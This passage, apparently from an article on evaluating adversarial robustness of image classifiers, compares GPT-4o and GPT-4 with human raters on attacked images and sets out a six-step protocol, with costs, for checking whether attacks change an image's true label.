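GPT-4o ranked the six attacks in roughly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.77). It did well on obvious edits and badly on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. On average, people rated AdvPP's images as probably modified, while GPT-4o rated them as probably real. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study, so Fazlija and colleagues recommend it as a rough first check.

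These ratings don't measure whether a model can name the class people see. The closest evidence is from the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave attacked images their original label much less often than people did. If GPT-4 had been the only rater, the study would have greatly overestimated how many images had lost their original label. Both models are old, and newer ones may well match people better.

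A stronger rater could still share weaknesses with the classifier under test. If an attack's faint features mislead both, the rater will give the same wrong label as the classifier, and the tester will count an ordinary error as a changed label. Measuring the rater's accuracy on unaltered photographs can't detect this problem. Testers have to compare the rater's labels with people's labels on attacked images, and repeat the comparison for each new type of attack.

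### A practical test

A test that allows for changed labels could run as follows:

1. Attack each photograph at several budgets and record the smallest change at which the model switches its answer, as well as the final image.
2. Draw random samples of the images that the model got wrong and of those it got right. With 400 of the former, an estimate that 11% are relabelled has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.
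3. Have about ten people label each image without a time limit, with buttons for "none of these" and for more than one class. Different people should label the originals, so that nobody recognises a picture.
4. Report the standard score together with the shares of errors on which people keep the original label, agree with the model, choose a third class or see no class. Report separately how many of the model's apparent successes people relabel.
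5. If the model's final answer matches people's, check the image at which it first switched. If people still give that image its original label, the photograph counts as a failure.
6. Use an automated rater for the remaining images only if it agrees with people on the sample, including the relabelled images.

Labelling 400 final images and their originals ten times each takes 8,000 answers. Fazlija and colleagues paid about £215 for 5,000 ratings, so at a similar rate this would cost around £350. Labelling the sample of apparent successes and the images at which the model first switched would add a comparable amount. The total is small compared with the cost of training a large robust network, but each network needs its own sample.
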